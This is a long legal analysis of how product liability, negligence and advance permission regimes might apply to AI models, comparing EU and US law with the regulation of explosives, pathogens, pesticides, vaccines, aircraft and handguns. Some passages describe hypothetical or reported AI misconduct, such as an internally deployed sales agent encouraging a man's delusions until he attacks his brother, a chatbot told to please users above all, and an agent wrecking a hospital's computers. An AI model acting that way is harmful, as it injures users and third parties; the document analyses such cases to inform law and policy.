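American judges are deciding case by case whether AI software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its new product liability directive, 2024/2853, lists software as a product, and the preamble mentions AI systems. The directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers as a subscription, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would not help it in Europe. The directive keeps the old exception for information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a chatbot company might argue that a harmful answer is only information too. No court has ruled on that argument under the new rules, which cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

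Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Victims will sue under national law, so if a government is late, the old rules will still apply, although its courts must interpret them in line with the directive as far as they can.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements and whether the product can keep learning after its release. They also judge the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, which may be long after the sale. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers never fully gives up control, so it can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a necessary security fix.

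The rules on evidence may matter most. A diabetic might end up in hospital after an AI app recommends ten times the right dose of insulin. If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, such as its test results, while protecting its trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also presumes a defect if the app obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if the developer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that she would have excessive difficulty proving her case, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but she is still in a much better position than Ledesma, the Texan builder who had to identify the specific fault in his truck.

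The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the pensioner defrauded with a chatbot's help would have no claim under it. A hospital trust whose computers an AI agent had wrecked would have no claim either, because it is not an individual.

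The EU also has rules that apply before an AI system causes harm. The AI Act, a separate law adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. Those requirements include managing risks, using suitable data, keeping records, allowing human oversight, and making the system accurate and secure. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do, or if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, exam marking and critical infrastructure. An independent body checks those devices, but providers check their own systems for most uses on the list. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

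The AI Act and the directive reinforce each other, because a court may presume that a system is defective if its developer broke one of the Act's safety requirements. But the assessment depends on what a system is for, and a frontier model has no specific purpose. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models.

A third European law, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, would have helped victims who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed, in some cases, that a company's carelessness had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with claims outside the product directive, such as the pensioner, therefore depend on national laws, which differ between countries.

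### A bill in Congress

US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee. The bill would declare AI systems to be products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises, and defects that make a system unreasonably dangerous. Victims and the federal and state attorneys general could sue. A business that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use unfair terms of service to avoid liability, and states could still pass stronger protections.

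The bill would rule out the argument that ChatGPT is a service, but families suing over a chatbot's design would still have to prove that the design was defective and caused the death. The bill would be less useful to people harmed by a model that no customer had used.

### Harm without a sale

American product liability law applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product. Ramakrishnan argues that it therefore doesn't cover much of what AI developers do, even if every court agrees that models are products.

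He imagines a dishonest employee who steals a poorly guarded model and uses one of its dangerous capabilities to kill many people. Product liability does not apply because the developer has not sold or distributed anything. It also does not apply if a foreign adversary intercepts the weights on their way to a government laboratory for classified testing, or if a developer considers a model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to a poorly vetted outside tester, where someone steals it.

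Internal deployment can cause harm in more ordinary ways. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on online message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product claim in the United States, because the company never distributed the model. He might have one under the European directive, which does not require a sale, but the company would have to have first used the model in the Union. The directive would probably not cover a model running only inside a Californian company.

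Product liability for open-weight releases may depend on the developer's motive, even though the model is equally dangerous to strangers whatever the motive. A company that gives a model away to increase demand for something else it sells has arguably distributed it commercially, so it may be liable. A developer with no such motive is almost certainly outside product liability. The European directive draws a similar line, excluding free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

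Courts could broaden the definition of distribution to fill these gaps, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would cause new problems. Product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution. If a developer that gives its model away without commercial motive is liable for a defect, then a hobbyist who downloads the model and puts it in a free app may be liable as well. Judges could make an exception for hobbyists, but each exception would make the law harder to predict. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, which applies in all these situations because it does not require a sale.

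### Behaviour that nobody designed

Ramakrishnan thinks that even after a sale, product law can direct a jury's attention to the wrong thing. California courts instruct jurors to consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had. This works when the fault lies in something engineers chose. If a developer gave a chatbot standing instructions to please its users above all, a jury can easily imagine better ones.

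Much of a model's behaviour comes instead from pre-training, in which an algorithm finds the weights by trial and error. Engineers may not know about a dangerous tendency until someone tests for it. If a developer gave its model sensible instructions but failed to discover such a tendency, the victim's real complaint is that the developer tested too little. Asking the jury about an alternative design is then an indirect way of asking how much testing a careful company would have done.

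Sharkey argues that victims can support a product claim by citing a developer's choices, including how it cleaned its data and tested its model. Ramakrishnan accepts this, but replies that focusing on the finished product can distort how much weight jurors give those choices. The problem is probably greater for a new model that had a dangerous tendency from the start than for a bad update like GPT-4o's, which jurors can compare with the previous version.

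The fault may also lie outside the model. Suppose a developer's software flags suspicious conversations for employees to review, and the employees miss a user who is preparing a cyberattack. The developer might have hired too few reviewers or trained them badly, even if nothing was wrong with the design of the model or the flagging software.

In many states victims can bring a negligence claim alongside a product claim. This reduces the difficulty but does not remove it, because the same jury usually hears both claims and judges might not let it decide them differently. In a case about the Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeals court held that General Motors could not have designed the vehicle negligently if its design was not defective. An AI developer might try to extend that reasoning to claims of careless testing or monitoring.

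Ramakrishnan's hardest case for product law is a developer that gives a very useful model to a private customer who is plainly too incompetent or reckless to be trusted with it. Nobody knows how to protect the model against catastrophic misuse, so no safer design is available. A victim would therefore struggle to prove a design defect, even though the developer should never have handed the model over.

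## Intrinsic hazard: explosives and pathogens

Explosives law, unlike product law, can punish a supplier just for selling to the wrong customer. Under the U.S. Code, a licensed dealer who knowingly sells dynamite to someone without a licence or permit commits a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

An intrinsic hazard is a danger that remains even when people make and handle a thing as intended. Plague bacteria are an example, because a thriving culture is more dangerous than a dead one. Improving the culture's quality would not protect people nearby, so the law concentrates on who holds it and where they keep it.

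In the United States, different agencies regulate explosives and dangerous pathogens, but the rules follow the same pattern. The government lists the materials it controls, and only people it has vetted and approved may hold them. Holders must follow storage rules, record transfers, undergo inspections and report anything that goes missing.

### A permit for dynamite

The US federal explosives statute, reprinted by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) in *Federal Explosives Law and Regulations* (2007), covers anything whose "primary or common purpose" is "to function by explosion". This includes dynamite but not petrol, which can explode but which people buy as fuel. ATF, which enforces the law, publishes a list of explosive materials every year. An unlisted material can still fall under the law if it meets the definition, according to PRIA's *2026 Explosives List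 Drops With Zero Changes*, a summary by a site that tracks federal rules.

Until 2003, people buying explosives in their own state generally needed no federal permit. The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 required a licence or permit "even for limited use", according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (2003). Under the current rules, in eCFR's *Subpart D—Licenses and Permits*, a limited permit costs $25, lasts a year and allows six purchases within the holder's state. A user permit costs $100, lasts three years and doesn't limit the number of purchases or restrict them to the holder's state.

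The owner sends ATF a photograph and fingerprints, and names every employee who will handle explosives. ATF checks whether the law disqualifies any of them. The statute bars, among others, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, most foreigners without permanent residence, and anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. If an employee fails the check, the owner has to move that person to other work before ATF will issue the permit. ATF has 90 days to decide.

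The owner also needs a suitable magazine, or store for explosives. The storage rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) describe five types. A permanent magazine for dynamite must resist bullets, fire, weather and theft. Masonry walls must be at least six inches thick, and doors must be quarter-inch steel lined with hardwood. The magazine must be a minimum distance from houses, railways and public roads, and the owner must tell the local fire authority where it is. Each door generally needs two locks or an equivalent, and someone must check for break-ins at least every seven days, according to ATF's *Explosives Storage Requirements*.

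The seller records who bought the dynamite and what they intend to use it for. ATF officers may enter the quarry's premises during business hours to examine its records and magazines, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). If any dynamite disappears, the owner must tell ATF and the local authorities within 24 hours of discovering the loss.

### Missing explosives and homemade bombs

At the end of fiscal 2025 there were 8,955 active explosives licences and permits, according to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. ATF carried out 3,304 compliance inspections that year and found no violations in 83% of them. By far the most common violation was failing to keep the daily inventory properly. ATF denied only two of the 920 applications it inspected, while 195 applicants withdrew or gave up. Some of those 195 may have realised they would fail, but the figures do not include their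 reasons.

Licence holders reported six thefts and 114 losses in 2025, according to ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report*. The usual explanations for a loss were bad paperwork or explosives that nobody could retrieve after a misfire. Each incident could involve one stick or a truckload, and the armed forces do not have to report thefts or losses. The numbers are still small for a country that used almost 3.2 billion pounds of explosives in 2022, the latest year in ATF's *Explosives in the United States* (2025).

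A better test is whether criminals get hold of the material. ATF's data on main charges cover 1,076 explosions from 2021 to 2025, some of them accidents. Dynamite was the main charge in two, fireworks and similar devices in 362, and homemade explosives in 86. In 415 cases the charge was unknown or not recorded. Police and bomb squads recorded recovering dynamite 460 times in those five years, so some is still in private hands. The permit system may well have kept most of it away from bombers. The figures don't show how many would-be bombers who couldn't get dynamite gave up and how many used something else.

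### Permission to keep anthrax

The anthrax letters of 2001 led Congress to tighten the rules on dangerous microbes. Earlier federal rules had covered transfers between laboratories but not possession. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run together, now controls possession, use and transfer. A select agent is a microbe or toxin that could severely threaten the health of people, animals or plants. The list includes the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease virus.

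Officials review the list every two years. According to a CDC notice copied by FR Tracker, their criteria for human diseases include how contagious the microbe is, whether doctors can treat the infection, and how easy the microbe is to produce or genetically alter. The Department of Agriculture published its latest revision in December 2024 (Justia, *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024*, 2024).

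A US university that wants to study anthrax has to register with the Federal Select Agent Program and tell it which agents the university will hold, who will have access, what work they will do and in which rooms. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which typically lasts three years. Registration can take much longer than getting a permit for dynamite. The program approved seven new registrations in 2024, and one of those applicants had been waiting since 2019.

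Everyone who will have access needs a security risk assessment, an electronic records check by the FBI that is valid for three years. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations and 8,902 people had approval. That year the FBI identified 18 applicants whom the law barred, most often because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious criminal conviction. Four of them appealed, all unsuccessfully.

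Registered laboratories need approval for each transfer. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one for every organisation. Even registered laboratories need separate permission for some experiments, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug if this could make the disease harder to control. In 2024 the program received two requests for restricted experiments, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved them.

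About half of the organisations hold Tier 1 agents, which pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. These include anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox. Federal regulations require extra security for these agents, including at least three physical barriers and an alarm system. Laboratories must also assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

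Biosafety levels set out the precautions a laboratory needs to protect its workers and the public from accidents. The standard American guide to them is a manual by the CDC and the National Institutes of Health. The level depends on the work as well as the microbe. For example, examining a patient's sample for anthrax may need only level 2, while growing large quantities of the bacterium needs level 3.

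| Level | Typical microbes | Main precautions | Select agent organisations approved, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Open bench, hand washing | None |
| 2 | Moderately dangerous | Limited access, a ventilated cabinet for work that could create a spray | 65 |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, cabinets for all open handling | 181 |
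| 4 | Often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits in an isolated laboratory | 8 |

Some organisations have laboratories at more than one level, so they appear in the table more than once.

### Accidents, and anthrax that was supposed to be dead

Laboratories reported nine losses of select agents in 2024 and no thefts. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, and in the ninth the laboratory recovered the missing material. Laboratories also filed 273 reports of releases, a category that covers needle injuries and bites from infected animals as well as leaks. More than two thirds of these reports came from unregistered laboratories, such as diagnostic laboratories that had handled a sample before anyone knew what was in it. Nobody fell ill in 2024, but one worker did in 2023, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's report for that year.

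The program also says that no laboratory worker has died from working with select agents in a regulated laboratory since the program began in 2003. That is a good record, but it depends on what counts as a select agent. In 2009, a researcher at the University of Chicago died of plague after working with a weakened strain that the rules exempted.

The absence of reported thefts is weaker evidence of security for pathogens than for explosives. An inventory check would reveal a missing stick of dynamite, but it would not reveal that someone had taken a trace of bacteria from a flask, which is enough to grow more.

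The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah shipped live anthrax by mistake for years. It grew the bacteria, irradiated the spores to kill them, and sent them out for research and for testing detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of these samples. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported that Dugway had made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world since 2004. Nobody is known to have become ill.

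Dugway's staff had passed their checks and its laboratory was registered. These controls did not help, because the rules exempt dead anthrax and Dugway believed its samples were dead, so it could send them by ordinary courier to unregistered laboratories. A Pentagon review blamed the lack of a proven standard method for killing the spores and confirming they were dead. In 2017 the government began requiring laboratories to validate their methods before treating a select agent as harmless.

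### What the rules cost researchers

Scientists had worried that the laws of 2001 and 2002 would drive people out of the field. Dias and colleagues tested this in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted published papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus, their authors and the collaborations between institutions, before and after the laws. For comparison, they looked at research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list.

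Most of these fears proved wrong. After 2002 there were more papers, more authors and more institutions working together, and research did not become concentrated in a few dominant laboratories. However, authors entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. American scientists also collaborated less with foreign scientists on anthrax work that did not need live, virulent bacteria, although their foreign collaboration on Ebola grew.

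The largest effect was on efficiency. American research funding per select agent paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. The rules probably caused only part of this. Federal spending on biodefence rose enormously after the anthrax letters, and a field that suddenly gets a lot of money will spend some of it on buildings, equipment and newcomers who take years to publish. The study is good evidence that the rules did not destroy the field, but weaker evidence of how much they reduced its efficiency.

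### The duty to guard it

Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a Florida newspaper company, died in October 2001 after inhaling spores from one of the anthrax letters. He was the first of five people the letters killed. His widow, Maureen, sued the federal government and Battelle, a research contractor, claiming that the anthrax had come from a laboratory with careless security.

The government replied that people normally have no legal duty to stop a stranger's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. A federal appeals court asked Florida's Supreme Court whether that was the law in Florida. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida court held that a laboratory handling material as dangerous as anthrax owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to prevent others from taking and spreading it. Unlike a bystander who merely fails to prevent a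 crime, the laboratory had created the risk of theft by growing and keeping anthrax.

Maureen Stevens did not need to show that the anthrax was defective or that her husband had been anyone's customer, but she would still have had to prove carelessness. *Stevens* is a negligence case, whereas American courts hold blasters liable for the damage they cause even when they have been careful, and nuclear plants have their own liability schemes. The court ruled only on whether the duty existed. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011 without admitting fault, so no court decided whether the security had been adequate.

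The case also shows why guarding against outsiders is not enough. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent the letters. He died before he could be tried, and in 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the culprit was authorized to enter the laboratory, and a check for criminal convictions probably would not have stopped him. The later requirement to monitor people who work with Tier 1 agents is aimed at this problem.

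### Hazard or risk: the case of pesticides

Hazard-based regulation is based on the harm a thing could do, while risk-based regulation also accounts for how likely that harm is. The European Union's pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, uses both.

The EU first asks what harm a pesticide's active ingredient can cause. If the evidence shows or strongly suggests that it causes inherited genetic damage in humans, the EU will not approve it, however carefully farmers might use it. The EU also generally rejects substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction, but it can approve them if people's exposure will be negligible, for instance because the pesticide stays inside a closed system. There is also a temporary exception for some substances that farmers need to fight a serious danger to crops. Ingredients that pass this stage go through a risk assessment, in which scientists compare expected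 exposure with the level they consider safe.

The two approaches can give opposite answers. For example, pesticide A might give cancer to one in 1,000 people exposed, with only 1,000 greenhouse workers exposed. Pesticide B might give cancer to one in 100,000, but leave traces in food that five million people eat. We would expect A to cause one case and B fifty. A regulator that looked only at the strength of the hazard would ban A first, while one that looked at the total risk would start with B.

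Supporters of hazard-based rules reply that nobody knows the exposure figures that precisely. Farmers lose their gloves and ignore instructions, and the company selling the pesticide often supplies the estimates. Supporters add that hazard-based rules are quicker to apply and harder to dispute. Critics answer that such rules can remove a useful product that endangers almost nobody, and that farmers may replace it with something worse. They also note that a hazard label may not show how large a danger is. The World Health Organization's cancer agency puts processed meat in the same category as tobacco because it is equally sure that both cause cancer, although tobacco kills far more people.

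Explosives law mixes the approaches differently, with hazard determining whether the rules apply and risk largely determining how strict they are. Anyone can buy up to 50 pounds of commercial black powder for an antique gun without a permit. Dynamite requires a permit in any quantity, but larger amounts must be stored further from the nearest house. Neither the explosives rules nor the select agent rules amount to a ban, unlike the EU's treatment of the worst pesticides.

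### What makes a list workable

Listing works only if inspectors can tell whether something is on the list. This is easy for a labelled stick of dynamite and usually possible for a microbe, which a laboratory can identify by its genes. It is harder when small differences matter. The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground, for example, could not reliably tell live anthrax from dead. Laboratories can also ask the Select Agent Program to exempt a weakened strain, and officials must then judge how dangerous it still is. In 2024 they refused such a request for a strain of African swine fever virus.

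The material also has to be scarce, or at least come from few places. The select agent list includes the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak but not SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. It does include laboratory-made hybrids of the two. A permit system could hardly have controlled a virus that millions of people were carrying. Explosives are plentiful, but most of the commercial supply passes through licensed manufacturers, importers and dealers, whom ATF can inspect.

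Locks, inventories and loss reports are designed for physical objects, and American law treats instructions differently. Nobody needs a licence to know how a bomb works, and under the U.S. Code, teaching someone to make one is a crime only if the teacher intends it to help with a violent federal crime or knows that the learner plans to commit one. People with the right knowledge can also make a listed item that is otherwise scarce. The list includes the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, which had disappeared from nature before scientists worked out its genetic sequence from preserved tissue and rebuilt it in 2005.

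Finally, controls work better when few people need the material. Checking 8,902 scientists is practical, and most people never notice that they cannot buy dynamite. Fertiliser is much harder to control. The bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 was mainly ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, mixed with fuel. A permit system as strict as the one for dynamite would have had to cover a great many farmers, nearly all of whom used the fertiliser only to grow crops.

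## Products that are dangerous without being defective

Unlike dynamite, vaccines are used by nearly everyone. Very occasionally, a vaccine seriously injures a patient even though it was made correctly and no safer formula is known. American law does not treat such a vaccine as defective, and it does not make patients apply for a permit. Lawmakers have instead combined parts of product law with parts of hazard law, in different ways for vaccines, medicines, aircraft and handguns.

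### Medicines that nobody can make safe

The American Law Institute's 1965 rule on defective products, section 402A, includes a note about "unavoidably unsafe products". The note, reprinted in The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Comment k*, covers products that nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. Its main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which fairly often seriously harmed patients. Doctors were still right to use it, because rabies meant a dreadful death. Under comment k, such a product is not defective if the manufacturer prepares it properly and provides adequate directions and warnings. Patients injured by the vaccine can therefore claim if the batch was contaminated, but not if it was properly prepared and came with an adequate warning.

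Hoffman (1993) observed in *Unavoidably Unsafe Products* that most qualifying products are medicines. States apply the comment differently. In Arkansas, according to the lawyers Bates and Jackson (2023), the defence works only if no feasible alternative design would achieve the product's purpose with less risk.

Comment k also covers experimental drugs that nobody has used for long enough to be sure they are safe, if the experience so far justifies selling them. An AI developer might claim similar protection, since nobody knows how to build a frontier model that never does anything dangerous. But the patient in the rabies example runs the risk, gets the benefit and can receive the warning. Warning a chatbot's users does not protect a stranger whom one of them attacks. Comment k also removes only strict liability, so a careless developer could still be liable for negligence.

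Joseph Page, a law professor, opposed the exemption in *Generic Product Risks* and argued for strict liability even when the danger comes from the nature of the product. Traynor's argument for spreading costs over all buyers supports Page's position, since a slightly higher price for each dose could pay for the care of the few people whom a vaccine disables. Congress later did something similar for childhood vaccines, but also protected the manufacturers.

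### Paying for vaccine injuries

Between 1978 and 1981, families filed nine lawsuits against manufacturers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, there were vaccine shortages.

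In 1986 Congress created a no-fault programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. A tax on each dose funds it. An official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they should appear. For instance, if someone goes into anaphylactic shock within four hours of a tetanus vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. People whose injuries are not in the table can also claim, but they have to prove that the vaccine was the cause. The programme pays lawyers even for unsuccessful claims, as long as the claims were reasonable.

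By August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 claims, found half of them eligible for compensation and paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that runs it. For claims filed from 2006 to 2024, it compensated 11,050 people, while manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion vaccine doses. That is about two people per million doses, although HRSA's summary gives the figure as one. Neither number is an injury rate, because about 60% of the compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, and some injured people never claim.

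Congress required officials to decide the programme's claims within 240 days, with limited exceptions, but HRSA reports that claims take two to three years on average.

Removing the need to prove fault does not guarantee generous payments either. This programme does not cover Covid-19 vaccines, as CBS News' *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court* explains. Claims for them go to a separate programme for emergency medical products. By June 2026, that programme had found only 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

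Someone unhappy with the main programme's decision can reject it and sue the manufacturer, but only on limited grounds. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a vaccination in 1992, when she was six months old. After the programme rejected her parents' claim, they sued the manufacturer, Lederle, arguing that it should have used a safer design. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1986 law barred all claims about a vaccine's design, though not claims about faulty manufacture. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented and would have protected manufacturers only where no feasible design could have avoided the side effect without raising the vaccine's cost or making it less useful.

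The vaccine programme compensates victims, but it gives manufacturers little reason to look for safer designs. Unlike ordinary liability, the tax a manufacturer pays does not fall when it improves its vaccine. The majority thought this acceptable because the 1986 law also gave federal agencies the job of promoting better vaccines. A similar fund for AI would need an agency able to promote safer AI systems.

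### Approval before sale

Vaccines go through the same federal approval process as prescription drugs. A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people. The first trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers and test mainly for dangerous side effects. Larger trials test for a suitable dose and signs that the drug works. The final trials, often with thousands of patients, compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then applies to sell the drug for a particular use. FDA reviewers decide whether it works for that use and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and approve the wording of the label.

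Drug trials often miss rare harms. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 50,000 has about a 6% chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 people. Companies must therefore keep reporting side effects after approval, and the FDA can require a new warning or withdraw the drug. Patients can also sue. This matters because, as the Supreme Court said in a passage Sharkey cites, the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs.

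In the United States, an airliner needs several approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA): a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the manufacturer's system of making copies, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. To get the type certificate, the manufacturer must show through calculations, ground tests and test flights that the design meets published standards. For example, a catastrophic system failure must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at about one per billion flight hours.

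Nobody could check that number by flying, because a thousand aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take 250 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers calculate it from the ways in which parts can fail, so it is only as accurate as their assumptions. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Bad sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Certification did not protect Boeing from lawsuits, and in 2021 the company accepted liability to the families of people killed in the second crash.

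### Guns that work

If someone shoots a shopkeeper with a handgun, the gun has worked as designed. The shopkeeper cannot easily show a defect, because a design that could not wound people would barely count as a handgun.

In 1985, Maryland's highest court tried to get around this for Olen Kelley, a grocery worker shot in a robbery. It agreed that the revolver was not defective and rejected the argument that selling handguns was an abnormally dangerous activity. But it created a new rule making companies strictly liable when criminals shot innocent people with the cheap, easily hidden guns known as Saturday night specials. Three years later, the state legislature abolished that liability and instead set up a board to decide which handguns dealers could sell.

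In 2005 Congress gave the industry wider protection with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over criminal misuse. One of its stated purposes is to stop suits over guns that "functioned as designed and intended". The act has exceptions, such as when a seller supplies someone likely to use the gun dangerously, or when a company knowingly breaks a law on gun sales or marketing and this causes the harm. Victims can also sue over a defect, but not if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun. In 2009 the Illinois Supreme Court applied this limit in the case of a 13-year-old who had killed his friend with a gun he thought was empty because he had removed the magazine. The friend's family argued that the gun should have been unable to fire without its magazine, but their claim failed because the shooting was legally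 a crime.

Mexico tried to use the exception for companies that break gun laws, alleging that seven American manufacturers had helped dealers to supply drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), which reprints much of the ruling. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But she wrote that helping a crime requires more than knowing that some customers will misuse a product, even if the company could do more to prevent it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Congress wanted legislatures, rather than courts, to decide what duties gun companies have. Everytown Law (2026), the legal arm of a gun control group, describes new state laws on the industry's conduct as a "new avenue" for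 lawsuits.

Under the U.S. Code, anyone who makes, imports or deals in firearms as a business needs a federal licence. Buyers and owners don't need one, although federal law bars some people, such as most of those with serious criminal convictions, from having guns. Thirteen states require a permit to buy at least some guns, according to Giffords, a gun control group.

### Two separate questions

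The table compares the legal position in the United States for six things. Where the answer depends on whom the victim sues, it gives both.

| | Must a victim prove a defect? | Does making or selling it need permission? | Does holding it need permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Yes | No | No |
| Vaccine | No, in the compensation programme. Yes, if suing the manufacturer, and a design defect does not count | Yes | Not for patients, but pharmacies and wholesalers need licences |
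| Handgun | Yes, for a claim about the gun itself, and even a defect is not enough after a criminal shooting | Yes, as a business | Not under federal law, but some states require it |
| Airliner | Yes, if suing the manufacturer. No, if a passenger on an international flight sues the airline | Yes | Not to own it, but flying it does |
| Dynamite | No, if suing a blaster. Yes, if suing the manufacturer over a faulty explosive | Yes | Yes, a permit to acquire it |
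| Anthrax | No, but under the Florida ruling in *Stevens* the victim must prove carelessness | Yes | Yes |

Under a treaty called the Montreal Convention, an airline is liable for up to about $200,000 in damages if an accident on board injures a passenger, even if the airline was not at fault and the aircraft had no defect. The airline can avoid paying more than that by proving it was not negligent.

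Whether victims have to prove a defect is therefore a separate question from whether the government has to give permission. Someone suing over a kettle has to prove a defect, although kettles don't need government permission. Blasting does need permission, and its victims can recover without proving a defect. A passenger suing Boeing has to prove a defect in an aircraft that also needed approval. In many states, a farmer whose cattle wander into a neighbour's crops is liable without any proof of a defect or carelessness, and generally needs no licence to keep cattle.

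The two questions affect each other in practice, because companies that submit to approval often want protection from lawsuits in return. American law has been inconsistent about granting it. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred a patient's claims over a burst heart catheter because the FDA had approved the device under its strictest procedure. A year later it let Diana Levine, a musician who had lost part of an arm after an injection, keep her compensation for an inadequate warning on an FDA-approved drug. The rulings differed mainly because Congress had expressly barred conflicting state requirements for devices but not for drugs. Anyone proposing drug-style approval for AI would have to decide whether approval should block lawsuits. The 737 MAX, which regulators approved despite a fatal flaw, is a reason to keep liability.

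### One purpose and known effects

A sceptic could reply that these combinations only work for things with a known purpose and measurable effects. FDA reviewers know which disease a drug is meant to treat, and aviation engineers know what an aircraft must do and how often its parts fail. The vaccine programme can presume causation because particular injuries appear within hours or days of particular vaccinations, and it can tax doses because they are easy to count. Ramakrishnan distinguishes narrow AI models, which might drive a car or diagnose diseases but not both, from general-purpose models that can work as speakers, tools and agents in many fields. A narrow model for reading X-rays fits the existing system for medical devices well, but a frontier model does not.

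The objection exaggerates how well people understood the older products. Doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has never approved. Congress created the vaccine programme while scientists were still arguing about whether the whooping cough vaccine caused brain damage, and researchers have since found a genetic cause for some of the cases. The objection is still a serious one against copying the details. An FDA-style reviewer would have to decide which of a frontier model's many uses to consider before weighing its benefits against its risks, and nobody could write a reliable table of AI injuries today.

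AI's lack of a single purpose does much less to undermine the separation between liability and permission. Officials can require a laboratory to lock up its anthrax without knowing what it hopes to discover, and a blaster's neighbour can claim for a cracked wall whatever the blasting was for. Permission can depend on security, and liability on the harm done. Ramakrishnan himself would add advance regulation to negligence liability, partly because he fears that liability alone would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

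## Generality

Generality is the ability of one model to do many unrelated tasks, and it means that a frontier model has no single purpose. A narrow program might only read X-rays, whereas a frontier model can describe an X-ray, explain it to the patient, draft the hospital's invoice and fix the software that sends it.

### Trouble for both frames

Under product law, whether a trait counts as a defect depends on how the product is used. A chatbot's tendency to invent convincing details is useful to a novelist but dangerous to a pharmacist, and the developer supplies both with the same weights. European courts consider a product's foreseeable uses, but almost any use of a general model is foreseeable. A developer can forbid medical questions in its terms of service, but if it knows that millions of people ask them anyway, it would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

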